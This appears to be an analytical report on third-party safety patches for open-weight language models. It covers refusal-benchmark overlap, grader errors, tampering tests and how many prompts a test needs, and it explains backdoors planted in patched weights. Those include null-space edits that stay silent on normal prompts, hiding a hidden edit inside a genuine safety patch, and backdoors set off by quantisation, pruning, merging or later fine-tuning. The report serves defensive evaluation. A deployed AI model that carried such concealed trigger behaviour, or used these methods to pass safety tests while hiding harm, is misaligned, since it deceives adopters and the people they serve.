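Publishers usually support a safety claim with what *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls refusal benchmarks, sets of harmful questions to which the only safe response is a refusal. Many of these benchmarks and much of the data used for safety training are public, and the two overlap. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), all 100 evaluation prompts from the benchmark AdvBench were also in the data used to compute the refusal direction, and two other well-known benchmarks shared the wording of some prompts with AdvBench. A patch can therefore train a model to refuse the benchmark's prompts but not much else.

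Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoSafe*, reported an unusually clear case of misleading scores in their own model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 7,000 examples covering suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence, aiming for refusals that would also support a person in distress. They first tested it on SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark with 44 categories of harm, using the 403 of its 440 prompts that were not in their training data. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 17.1% to 0.0%. They then used XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones in similar wording. Refusals of the safe prompts fell from 13.2% to 3.6%, an improvement, but refusals of the unsafe prompts also fell, from 59.0% to 17.0%.

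A publisher who stopped after the first two results could have advertised the model as refusing every harmful request and fewer harmless ones. Barmina and colleagues think the model probably treats the unsafe XSTest prompts as outside the five areas it was trained on. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because SORRY-Bench also covers many categories outside those areas.

Different language models graded the two tests, so a supportive reply without a clear refusal may have counted as a refusal in one and as compliance in the other. An adopter would have to read the answers to find out. Adding the team's instructions to the original model's prompt, without changing the weights, raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts to 78.5%, but also raised refusals of safe ones to 24.0%.

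*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar gap in guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a text is harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on 1,300 public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on 145 new ones. Memorisation of the public prompts may explain only part of the drop, because those prompts were openly harmful and the new ones hid the harm in context. Whatever the cause, the public score was a poor guide to how the classifier would handle new requests.

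Han and Takahashi found models that opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. A person who reads the whole answer will notice this, but an automated grader may not. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models for this weakness by inserting a stock refusal into answers already labelled harmful and counting how often the verdict changed to harmless.

Graders can miscount refusals in both directions. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, a search for stock phrases missed genuine refusals, and answers cut off at the length limit could be mistaken for refusals. On 100 harmless prompts, counting the cut-off answers as refusals would have raised the false-refusal rate from 5% to 26%.

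The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the patch. Han and Takahashi scored the same answers from the small Llama models in several ways. Their patch improved safety by 8.5 points under a majority vote of three graders, by 1.2 points under a list of refusal phrases, and by 26.6 points when a single grader's vote for "refusal" was enough. A less careful publisher could have reported only the largest figure while describing the method accurately.

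Safety gaps in other languages and in tool use are easy to miss because many benchmarks don't cover them. Barmina and colleagues trained their model in English on single questions, and they leave open how it behaves in other languages or in longer conversations. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which safety failed across languages after narrow fine-tuning. Testing only an agent's text won't show what it does with its tools. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on harmful examples scored 3.3 points better than the original on Han and Takahashi's safety tests but 22.4 points worse on their cyber tests, which include tests of coding agents.

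Refusals can also hide lost ability. A model that can no longer answer hard questions can't give an attacker much help, so its safety score may rise as it gets worse. One of Han and Takahashi's cruder variants raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 13.9 points but lowered their knowledge and reasoning score from 22.0 to 6.1. A Qwen model that its publisher had trained to call tools scored 18.5 points better than the original on safety but 29.7 points worse on accepting harmless requests. An adopter who saw only the safety scores would think both changes were successes.

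### The audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi measured these effects in an audit before applying their patch. They compared 20 public models from four families with the developers' own instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The audit used the same 15 benchmarks and 12,538 prompts as the test of the patch, and the scores come from the roughly 40% of prompts not used to derive the patch. On average, the eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B panel scored 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruct model.

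That average overstates the damage from fine-tuning because one of the eight models is Llama-3.2-1B, the pretrained model that Meta released alongside the instruct version. It scored 17.5 points below the instruct model, but it never had instruct training, so fine-tuning didn't cause that gap. Han and Takahashi state that they count it as a fine-tune. Without it, the mean loss is about 3.1 points.

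Aegis-SFT-DPO, which scored 14.2 points below the instruct model, also started from the pretrained model. Its model card, *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, and the publisher's training recipe, *llama 3.2 safe finetuning*, both give this starting point. The card nevertheless advertises "content-safe" instruction following and rates the model's safety awareness as "Enhanced" compared with base Llama 3.2, but gives no measurements.

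The publisher trained the model very lightly, using 500 examples and about 40 minutes on a free GPU. Based on the settings in the model card, the first stage made about 100 updates to the weights, with the step size still increasing throughout, and the second stage made about a dozen. The result scored 3.3 points above the pretrained model it started from, so "enhanced" may be accurate relative to that model. But an adopter who wanted a safe small Llama would have done much better with Meta's instruct model, which is just as easy to download.

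In the weight matrix that Han and Takahashi compared, Aegis differs from the instruct model by 18.3%, as much as the pretrained model does. A code assistant in the panel differs by the same amount, which suggests that it too started from the pretrained model. The other five fine-tunes lost only 0.9 points on average. The audit is therefore better evidence that publishers start from models without safeguards than that fine-tuning destroys safeguards.

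Aegis's score also needs careful interpretation because some of its answers were nonsense, and a model can get a low safety score by answering incoherently as well as by helping with harmful requests. When asked for a message encouraging teenagers to use drugs, it began with an instruction to read a user's profile and send an email. The graders recorded a successful attack because they had been instructed to count any answer that didn't clearly refuse. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it produced a question about the next full moon, and the graders recorded that it had accepted a harmless request.

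The models whose publishers openly removed refusals are more worrying for anyone who relies on such tests. The table shows how much each model's score differed from that of its original, and a negative number means the modified model was less safe.

| Model | What its publisher did | Safety | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, 1B | Trained it for content safety | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| Abliterated Llama, 1B | Removed refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 |
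| Uncensored Llama, 8B | Removed refusals | +3.8 | −6.1 |
| Abliterated Qwen, 27B | Removed refusals | −6.4 | −7.0 |
| Jailbreak Qwen, 27B | Trained it to comply | −0.3 | +3.0 |

The model advertised as safe did far worse than two advertised as unsafe. The abliterated 1-billion-parameter Llama lost only 1.9 points, and the "uncensored" Llama scored better on safety than Meta's original.

One possible explanation is that the edit to the small Llama hardly worked. The model still refused the request about teenagers and drugs. Erasing the refusal direction should also have brought its activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together, but at the layer Han and Takahashi measured, they were as far apart as the instruct model's. Successful removal has a much larger effect. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed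 refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and attack success on three benchmarks rose from 5–13% to 85–97%. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, so a single edited model would show a smaller increase, though probably still far more than 1.9 points.

The tests are also crude. Meta's instruct model scored only 55.8 out of 100 on safety, and the three graders often disagreed. Han and Takahashi also used the same system prompt to instruct every model to refuse unsafe requests. This made the comparison fairer, but it may have restored some refusals in models that would otherwise comply. An adopter who uses a different system prompt, or none, could get quite different results.

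Some differences in the safety score could also be due to chance. The score is an unweighted average of five benchmarks, so about 100 prompt-injection tests count as much as 560 jailbreaks. At these sizes, sampling error alone could move the difference between two models by up to about four points in either direction. The 14.2-point gap for Aegis is far outside that range, but the 1.9-point loss and the 3.8-point gain are within it.

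A test can show that a patched model has kept its safeguards only if it can distinguish the original model from a version without refusals. An adopter can check this by also testing a model known to comply with harmful requests. If that model scores nearly as well as the original, a good score for the patched model is little evidence that its safeguards are intact.

### How well safeguards survive later changes

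A patch can pass every test at release and still stop protecting the model after a small change. This matters most to adopters who will fine-tune the model or pass its weights on to others.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks on refusals. They searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which also measures how specific and convincing an answer is. They counted a tampered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the results would have included some models that looked very harmful but had lost most of their ability.

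Every model's worst result was above 0.74. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and limited tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had hardened against tampering. Most did no better than the original. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the original. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

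They also trained seven published defences into three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would achieve, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps.

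Tampering doesn't require training. Kuo and colleagues found that simple training-free attacks raised attack success on hardened models to between 16% and 96%, in most cases from below 10%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another 2026 study, tested three models and also found large increases in harmful answers, including in a model designed to become useless when someone fine-tunes it for harm. A defence that Kuo and colleagues built against one of these attacks helped, but it raised refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11% on a small Gemma model.

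The ordinary 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in TamperBench already reached worst-case harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.90, so a patch can't make resistance to a determined attacker much worse. An adopter might notice a difference under milder changes. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, but one hardened Llama held up somewhat better than the original, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 instead of 0.35. Hossain and colleagues tested a short fine-tune in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. A carefully tuned defence reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this fine-tune from 0.56 to 0.07, although the full-strength attack still defeated it. A patch may therefore protect adopters from their own accidents, even if claims that it resists attackers are very doubtful.

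### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose that an adopter tries 3,000 harmful prompts and the patched model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

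p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 prompts, the upper limit on the share of harmful requests the model answers is about 0.1%. A service that receives a million harmful requests could answer about a thousand. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, the limit rises to about 0.125%.

Barmina and colleagues' model complied with none of 403 SORRY-Bench prompts, which puts its failure rate on such prompts below about 0.7%. That limit applies only to prompts of the kind tested. The same model failed to refuse 83% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Testing it on more SORRY-Bench prompts would have lowered the limit without revealing the failures on XSTest.

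Rewording the same prompts doesn't solve this either. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others, so 19 versions are not 19 independent tests. Rewordings can still show whether a small change of wording flips the model's decision. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of needless refusals can't detect such flips because they score each prompt separately. An adopter who includes rewordings should count each group as roughly one prompt when calculating the limit.

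Comparing two models takes more prompts than people tend to expect. Suppose the original fails on 2% of harmful prompts and the patched model on 4%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140. With the 320 prompts Microsoft used to evaluate its DeepSeek patch for harm, an adopter would notice the doubling only about a third of the time. Rarer failures need far more prompts, and telling 0.2% from 0.4% takes about 11,700 per model.

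Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the adopter can then look only at those where the models' results differ. If the patched model fails on every prompt the original fails on, plus another 2% of prompts, about 390 prompts are enough. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the adopter still needs about 1,140.

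## Backdoors carried in the patched weights

The sample sizes above only help if the adopter's test prompts resemble the prompts that trigger the failure. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses which prompts trigger the harmful behaviour and keeps them secret, so even a very large test may include none of them.

### What makes a hidden behaviour a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that has learned to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. In the backdoored version, a short phrase before the question makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before, and its answers contain no hint of the phrase.

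A language model gives a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Researchers call such a rule a policy. A backdoored model has two policies in one set of weights:

P(y | x) = P_normal(y | x) if x does not contain the trigger

P(y | x) = P_hidden(y | x) if x contains the trigger

The attacker wants P_normal to look like the behaviour of an honest model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks triggered by long passages, topics or cues in another language, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a class of patterns rather than a single string.

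Taken alone, this definition covers nearly every useful model. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The instruction changes the distribution of the model's answers, so it works mechanically much as a trigger does. A model contains an almost unlimited number of such conditions. But it would be strange to call a model backdoored for doing what the user asked, since the user can see the instruction, knows what it will do and wants that result.

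Adding concealment to the definition resolves the Spanish case but not every other one. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a model that learned during its initial training to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The phrase triggered the switch 98.9% of the time. Someone who hadn't read about the phrase would be very unlikely to find it, but switching to French does little damage, which is partly why the researchers chose this model.

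A secret condition can even protect the adopter. Li and colleagues tested a defence called BackdoorAlign, in which the operator puts a string unknown to users before each prompt to make the model behave more safely.

By contrast, the agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) send private data to an attacker when a request contains certain words. They did so for more than 94% of triggered requests in every configuration, while their scores on an ordinary chat benchmark fell by less than 1%. The adopter doesn't know about the trigger words and is harmed when a request contains them.

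So a backdoor is a conditional policy that someone has concealed from the adopter and that harms the adopter or the people the adopter serves. PoisonGPT loosely fits this definition, with questions about the first moon landing as the trigger. Whether a behavior is harmful depends on the use. A switch to French is merely odd in a chat window but could break software that expects English. An adopter who found even a harmless undisclosed trigger in a safety patch would have good reason to stop trusting the patch's publisher.

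### How an edit can stay silent under testing

If someone adds a change Δ to a weight matrix W, the output for an incoming activation k becomes

(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk

The activations that normal prompts produce at this point in the model form the columns of a matrix K₀. If ΔK₀ = 0, the change adds nothing to the output for any of these prompts, so the later layers receive exactly what they received before and the model gives the same answers.

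Suppose activations had only three numbers and normal prompts always produced a zero in the third place, as in (2, 5, 0). A change to the weights whose effect depends only on the third number would then do nothing on normal prompts, however many the adopter tried, but it would alter the output for a prompt that produced (2, 5, 4).

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and normal prompts use some directions heavily and others hardly at all. An edit that reads mostly the little-used directions makes ΔK₀ close to 0, but not exactly 0. The attacker also has to estimate K₀ from a limited sample of prompts. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) say this condition guarantees that their edit stays silent, but they acknowledge that normal prompts unlike their sample could weaken the guarantee. If the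 edit affects the model's behavior on the adopter's prompts, an ordinary test has some chance of detecting it.

### How well edited backdoors work

Yin and colleagues edited chat models so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests. After earlier edits of this kind, models often began by agreeing, then refused or gave harmless advice. Yin and colleagues' edit instead moves the activations themselves away from refusal, so it relies on the same sort of direction that Han and Takahashi's safety patch amplifies.

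The table shows the percentage of harmful answers Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave on four sets of harmful requests. For comparison, it includes results for a backdoor that Yin and colleagues trained into the model by fine-tuning.

| Test set | Original, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, trigger | Fine-tuned, no trigger | Fine-tuned, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | 1.4 | 2.3 | 53.5 | 0.1 | 44.7 |
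| Misuse | 19.7 | 22.0 | 52.8 | 0.7 | 67.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 17.8 | 25.4 | 68.8 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| DAN | 33.1 | 32.1 | 83.3 | 1.8 | 48.9 |

On StrongREJECT, the edited model gave harmful answers 53.5% of the time with the trigger and 2.3% without it. It kept 98.6% of the original model's score, averaged over tests of instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics. Without the condition on K₀, it gave harmful answers to 63.7% of untriggered prompts, which any safety test would have detected.

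Even without the trigger, harmful answers rose by 7.6 points on Do-Not-Answer and 0.9 points on StrongREJECT. By the formula for comparing two models, an adopter would need about 460 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, and about 3,500 for the second. Detecting either would show only that the safeguard was weaker, since a poorly made patch with no backdoor could produce the same numbers.

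The fine-tuned backdoor is more troubling for anyone who relies on safety scores. Without the trigger, that model was much safer than the original on all four test sets, and its rate of harmful answers on DAN fell from 33.1% to 1.8%. An adopter who looked only at these tests would have taken it for a very good safety patch. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did fall from 74.6 to 48.8, but the safety patches described earlier sometimes damaged general ability too, so a drop like this isn't a reliable sign of a backdoor.

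Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had less success when they later reconstructed the edit in *SAFETYEDIT* and tested it on 191 requests from HarmBench. Without the trigger, the edited Llama-3-8B appeared to comply with 24.6% of them, compared with 2.1% for the unedited model. A few dozen prompts would usually be enough to reveal a gap that large. On the newer Qwen3 models, their version didn't respond selectively to the trigger at all. They were comparing the edit with an attack of their own, and their reconstruction may differ from the original, so their results don't refute the published figures, but they do suggest that a silent edit is harder to make than those figures imply.

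Their own attack, SAFETYEDIT, which makes a model less safe despite its name, was harder to notice. With the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests in JailbreakBench, another standard set. Without the trigger, the rate was 6%, about the same as the unedited model's 5%. The attack also worked on Qwen3.

### The cost of making an edit

Until recently, these edits took some expertise. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, to make them. They described the backdoor in plain words and supplied a few hundred labelled reviews, and DeepSeek Flash worked out the edit without training the target model. All 18 runs produced a working backdoor. The average run took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees.

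The backdoor made three small models, of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, label positive reviews as negative. It worked on 99.2% of positive reviews of the kind used for the editing, and on 97.6% of those from another website. Averaged over the runs, no general benchmark score changed by more than 1.7 points, though one run lost 6.25 points on GSM8K. The smallest edit changed 6,144 of Llama-3.2-1B's 1.24 billion parameters.

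Liu and colleagues also found that an accuracy score can hide changes in a model's answers. On ordinary reviews, one kind of mistake became 0.73 points more common in the edited Llama models and the opposite kind became 0.55 points less common. Overall accuracy therefore moved by only 0.09 points, although about 46 answers in each test had changed. An adopter can see such changes by comparing the original and edited models' answers prompt by prompt, but not by comparing their total scores.

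The experiment shows that selective edits have become cheap and no longer need an expert. But flipping a one-word label is much easier than making a model write a detailed harmful answer, so the experiment does not yet show that $1.74 is enough to make the kind of backdoor Yin and colleagues made.

### Evidence that backdoors fail or leave traces

A May 2026 evaluation by Li and colleagues seems to point the other way. They ran attacks and defences from different papers on the same models with the same scoring, and concluded that weight-editing attacks lose much of their effect on newer open models. In their tests, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 40%, whereas the attack's inventors had reported nearly perfect results on the much older GPT-2.

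The conclusion is broader than the experiment behind it. Li and colleagues tested one weight-editing attack, BadEdit, on three models of one to four billion parameters, all without chat training. The two Llama models could barely do the tasks. The larger one classified 49.9% of film reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. It is hard to tell from such a model how well a backdoor would work in one that people use.

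Other methods succeeded far more often on the same or similar models. BadEdit succeeded 20.7% of the time on film reviews with Llama-3.2-1B, whereas Liu and colleagues' edits to the same model succeeded at least 98% of the time on the kind of review used for editing. The tasks weren't identical, but both involved telling positive reviews from negative ones. In Li and colleagues' own evaluation, an attack that trains the backdoor into the model reached 100% on all three models, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 90% and 96%. The most likely explanation is that BadEdit, an early method, transfers badly to newer models, so its low success rate doesn't show that recent models are protected.

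An adopter is more likely to notice a backdoor that also affects ordinary behaviour. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, five small models learned to produce a malicious download command when an instruction contained the trigger. All five did so every time, but four also produced the command in 70% to 100% of ordinary tasks. Anyone who tried those four would have noticed almost immediately. A weaker version of the attack affected ordinary tasks less but also failed more often, and on one model it never worked.

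Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with models given the same kind of fine-tuning without poisoned data. Most of the backdoored models they checked didn't comply with harmful requests when the trigger was missing, and scores on three common benchmarks hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, accuracy changed by −7.5 to +10 points. The models also became easier to jailbreak by ordinary means, and many words that nobody had planted worked as triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) also reports unexpected changes on TruthfulQA.

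These traces are useful but don't identify a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could recognise the shift on TruthfulQA because they had a clean fine-tune to compare with, whereas an adopter usually has only the original model. Fine-tuning without a backdoor can also shift benchmark scores and weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues describe their attacks as naive and expect a serious attacker to avoid damage that would keep a model from being used.

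### Why passing the safety benchmarks proves so little

Excellent safety scores do not show that a model has no backdoor. An adopter can verify a publisher's scores by running the benchmark, but a backdoored model could score just as well. It answers badly when the trigger is present, and a public benchmark is unlikely to contain a trigger that the attacker chose in secret.

Adding random phrases to the test prompts won't fix this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

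100,000⁵ = (10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵

An adopter who tried a million of them every second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. The limit of roughly 3/n from the previous section doesn't apply to prompts that contain the trigger.

The count assumes that only one exact string works and that the tester guesses blindly, neither of which is quite true in practice. Gaperon's Latin phrase worked at least 96% of the time in five of its six possible word orders, and about 70% of the time when completely reversed. But having six working strings instead of one barely improves the odds of finding one among 10²⁵ possibilities. Short triggers are easier to find. A tester can try all 100,000 possibilities for a single-token trigger, and scanners that use the model's weights can narrow the search further.

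Backdoors can also activate by accident. The data-leaking agents leaked data on 0.1% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary requests, or about 5 to 60 times, depending on the model and the trigger. A benchmark that grades only the text of the answers could miss all of these leaks. An adopter who recorded every tool call and outgoing connection during the same test would have a good chance of seeing at least one.

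When the trigger is a topic, the size of the vocabulary hardly matters, because ordinary users will activate the backdoor without knowing it exists. Li and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make models write negatively about one politician. It changed the tone of about 70% of answers about him and at most 0.5% of answers about comparable subjects, although the answers became more positive, not more negative. A broad benchmark might include a handful of questions on the chosen topic, and their effect would disappear in the average. Reporting results by topic would help only if the tester's categories happened to separate the attacker's topic from the others.

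### Can one patch improve safety and hide a backdoor?

In Yin and colleagues' comparison, the model with the fine-tuned backdoor gave fewer harmful answers than the original until the trigger appeared. The researchers trained the backdoor as an attack and didn't present it as a safety patch, but an adopter would have seen the same improvement in the scores.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested an attack in which the attacker supplies training data designed to both raise a benchmark score and plant a backdoor. The higher score gives developers a reason to use the data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario they tried, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new triggered prompts.

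One of the benchmarks was an unaltered version of FalseReject, which measures how well models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous. After training on the poisoned data, a Qwen model scored 90.3 and a Gemma model 86.6, compared with 53.0 and 50.2 after equally long training on general examples. But the same two models flatly refused 91.7% and 99.7% of harmless requests about topics such as preventing self-harm or making an overdose less likely. A publisher could have used accurate figures to advertise them as models that no longer refuse harmless requests, and they would have turned away people looking for help in a crisis.

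An honest publisher can pass on a backdoor unknowingly by training a patch on a poisoned public dataset. Several of the patches described earlier were trained partly on public datasets. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exact figures could vary. When they used preference training instead, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

A dishonest publisher might take a more direct route and add a hidden edit to a genuine safety patch. If S is the safety edit and Δ is the hidden one, the patched matrix gives

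(W + S + Δ)k = (W + S)k + Δk

For a normal prompt, Δk is close to zero, so the output is nearly the same as with the honest patch alone. The adopter sees the improvement from S, and Δ noticeably changes the output only when the trigger is present. The publisher can save the sum as a full checkpoint or a single adapter, and neither format records that the change came from two sources.

This is an inference, because none of these studies added a hidden edit to a working safety patch and measured the result. The equation describes one matrix, but a model has many layers. The safety edit changes the activations that reach later layers, so a hidden edit that had no effect without its trigger in the original model might have one in the patched model. The two edits could also interfere, since one strengthens refusal and the other suppresses it. Neither problem looks like a serious obstacle to a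 publisher who controls both edits and can test the combination before releasing it.

Experiments with adapters support the inference. *LoRATK* (2024) describes merging a backdoor adapter with a harmless mathematics adapter, without further training. Li and colleagues repeated the merge with an adapter for answering everyday questions. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both adapters still worked after the merge. Refusals of 99 jailbreak prompts fell from about 98% to about 10%, while accuracy on the everyday task changed by only one point. But Li and colleagues didn't report how often the merged model refused harmful requests without the trigger, and a fake safety patch would have to make the model refuse those reliably.

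A genuine safety edit might help conceal the hidden one. Yin and colleagues' edit raised harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer by 7.6 points without the trigger, which a careful adopter could have noticed. If the same release also contained a safety edit that lowered harmful answers by 15 points, and the effects added up, the adopter would see harmful answers fall by 7.4 points and have no reason to suspect a hidden edit.

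## How later fine-tuning, compression and merging activate or remove a backdoor

The tests described so far check the model as the publisher released it, but many adopters change its weights before running it. They compress it to fit their hardware, fine-tune it on their own data or merge it with another model. An attacker can prepare a model that passes its tests as downloaded and misbehaves only after one of these changes. The change acts as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to get a secret phrase into anybody's prompt. Such changes might also remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

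### Models that turn harmful when quantised

Quantisation is probably the most common of these steps. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) notes that people with limited computing power typically download a model and quantise it themselves. With GGUF files, someone else usually converts the model and uploads the result.

Quantisation rounds the weights. If a format stored only multiples of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantised model, and some of them can behave well even if the quantised model doesn't.

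*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) first showed that quantisation can activate hidden behaviour in language models, using models of one to seven billion parameters. The original StarCoder-3b, a coding model, wrote code without the tested security flaws 70.5% of the time. A version prepared for the attack did so 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time after 8-bit quantisation. The attack also worked on Phi-3-mini, a safety-trained chat model. A prepared version mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of its answers at full precision and in 72.3% after quantisation.

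*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF formats. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that four small chat models answered.

| Model | Original, full precision | Prepared, full precision | Prepared, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
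| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

At full precision, the prepared Llama-3.2-3B looks like an excellent safety patch. It answered none of the harmful requests, its refusal rate on harmless requests was only 0.9 points higher than the original's, and it kept its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Few of the non-malicious patches described earlier did as well. But the 4-bit version answers three quarters of harmful requests, even if the adopter has verified the publisher's signature, reproduced the published safety scores and got the 4-bit file from an honest converter.

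Some formats are harder to exploit. When the same method was used against GPTQ, another 4-bit format, the quantised model still wrote secure code 42.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for GGUF, and the advertising version of the attack hardly worked. A good result in one format is therefore weak evidence about another.

Adding a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantising them can defeat the attack, because it disturbs the precise values that make them round to the harmful model. In the 2024 experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from a quantised Phi-2 model from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss on a coding test. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's coding ability. The right amount also varies between models. In the GGUF experiments, 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B, but Llama-3.1-8B needed only 0.0001 and began to lose ability at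 0.001. Egashira and colleagues found these levels by trying several against an attack they had built, but an adopter who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't tell when the noise has removed it.

Adapters carry the same risk. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes only a LoRA adapter and doesn't know which quantisation settings the victim will use. The original model is unchanged, so checking it against the developer's hashes would not reveal the attack.

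### Pruning and merging as triggers

Pruning saves memory by setting the weights that seem least important to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) modified five models of seven to nine billion parameters so that pruning would activate a hidden behaviour. They targeted the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Before pruning, their modified Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.0% of 300 harmful requests, compared with 7.3% for the original. After a method called Wanda removed half the weights, the modified model answered 92.3% and the original 16.3%. Another method, SparseGPT, activated the behaviour less reliably in this model, which then answered 36.0%.

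Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, often by averaging them, to get one model with all their skills. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, modified pairs of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Once merged, the modified models gave harmful answers to 71.9–85.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 1.9–24.0% for merges of the unmodified models.

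The paper describes the prepared models, before merging, as about as safe as the originals, but its figures contradict this for two of the three chat models. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3% with Llama 2 and from 1.0% to 23.3% with Llama 3. By the formula for comparing two models, about 30 prompts per model would usually reveal the Llama 3 increase.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-hidden version. Its backdoor worked no better than chance in the separate models, which detectors did not flag, but it worked nearly every time after they were merged. Both attacks require the adopter to merge models prepared by the same attacker, so they are less of a threat to someone who merges a patch only with models from unrelated developers.

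### Behaviour that ordinary fine-tuning activates

In *Watch Your Steps*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can prepare a model so that fine-tuning it on harmless data activates a backdoor. This can happen even though the adopter chooses the data and settings and would reasonably expect to control the result. The researchers tested models of up to three billion parameters and assumed that the attacker knew neither the adopter's data nor the settings.

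The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four public datasets.

| Adopter's training data | Original model | Prepared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Coding | 42.7 | 89.9 |
| Mathematics | 24.2 | 94.7 |
| Medical questions | 22.5 | 92.1 |

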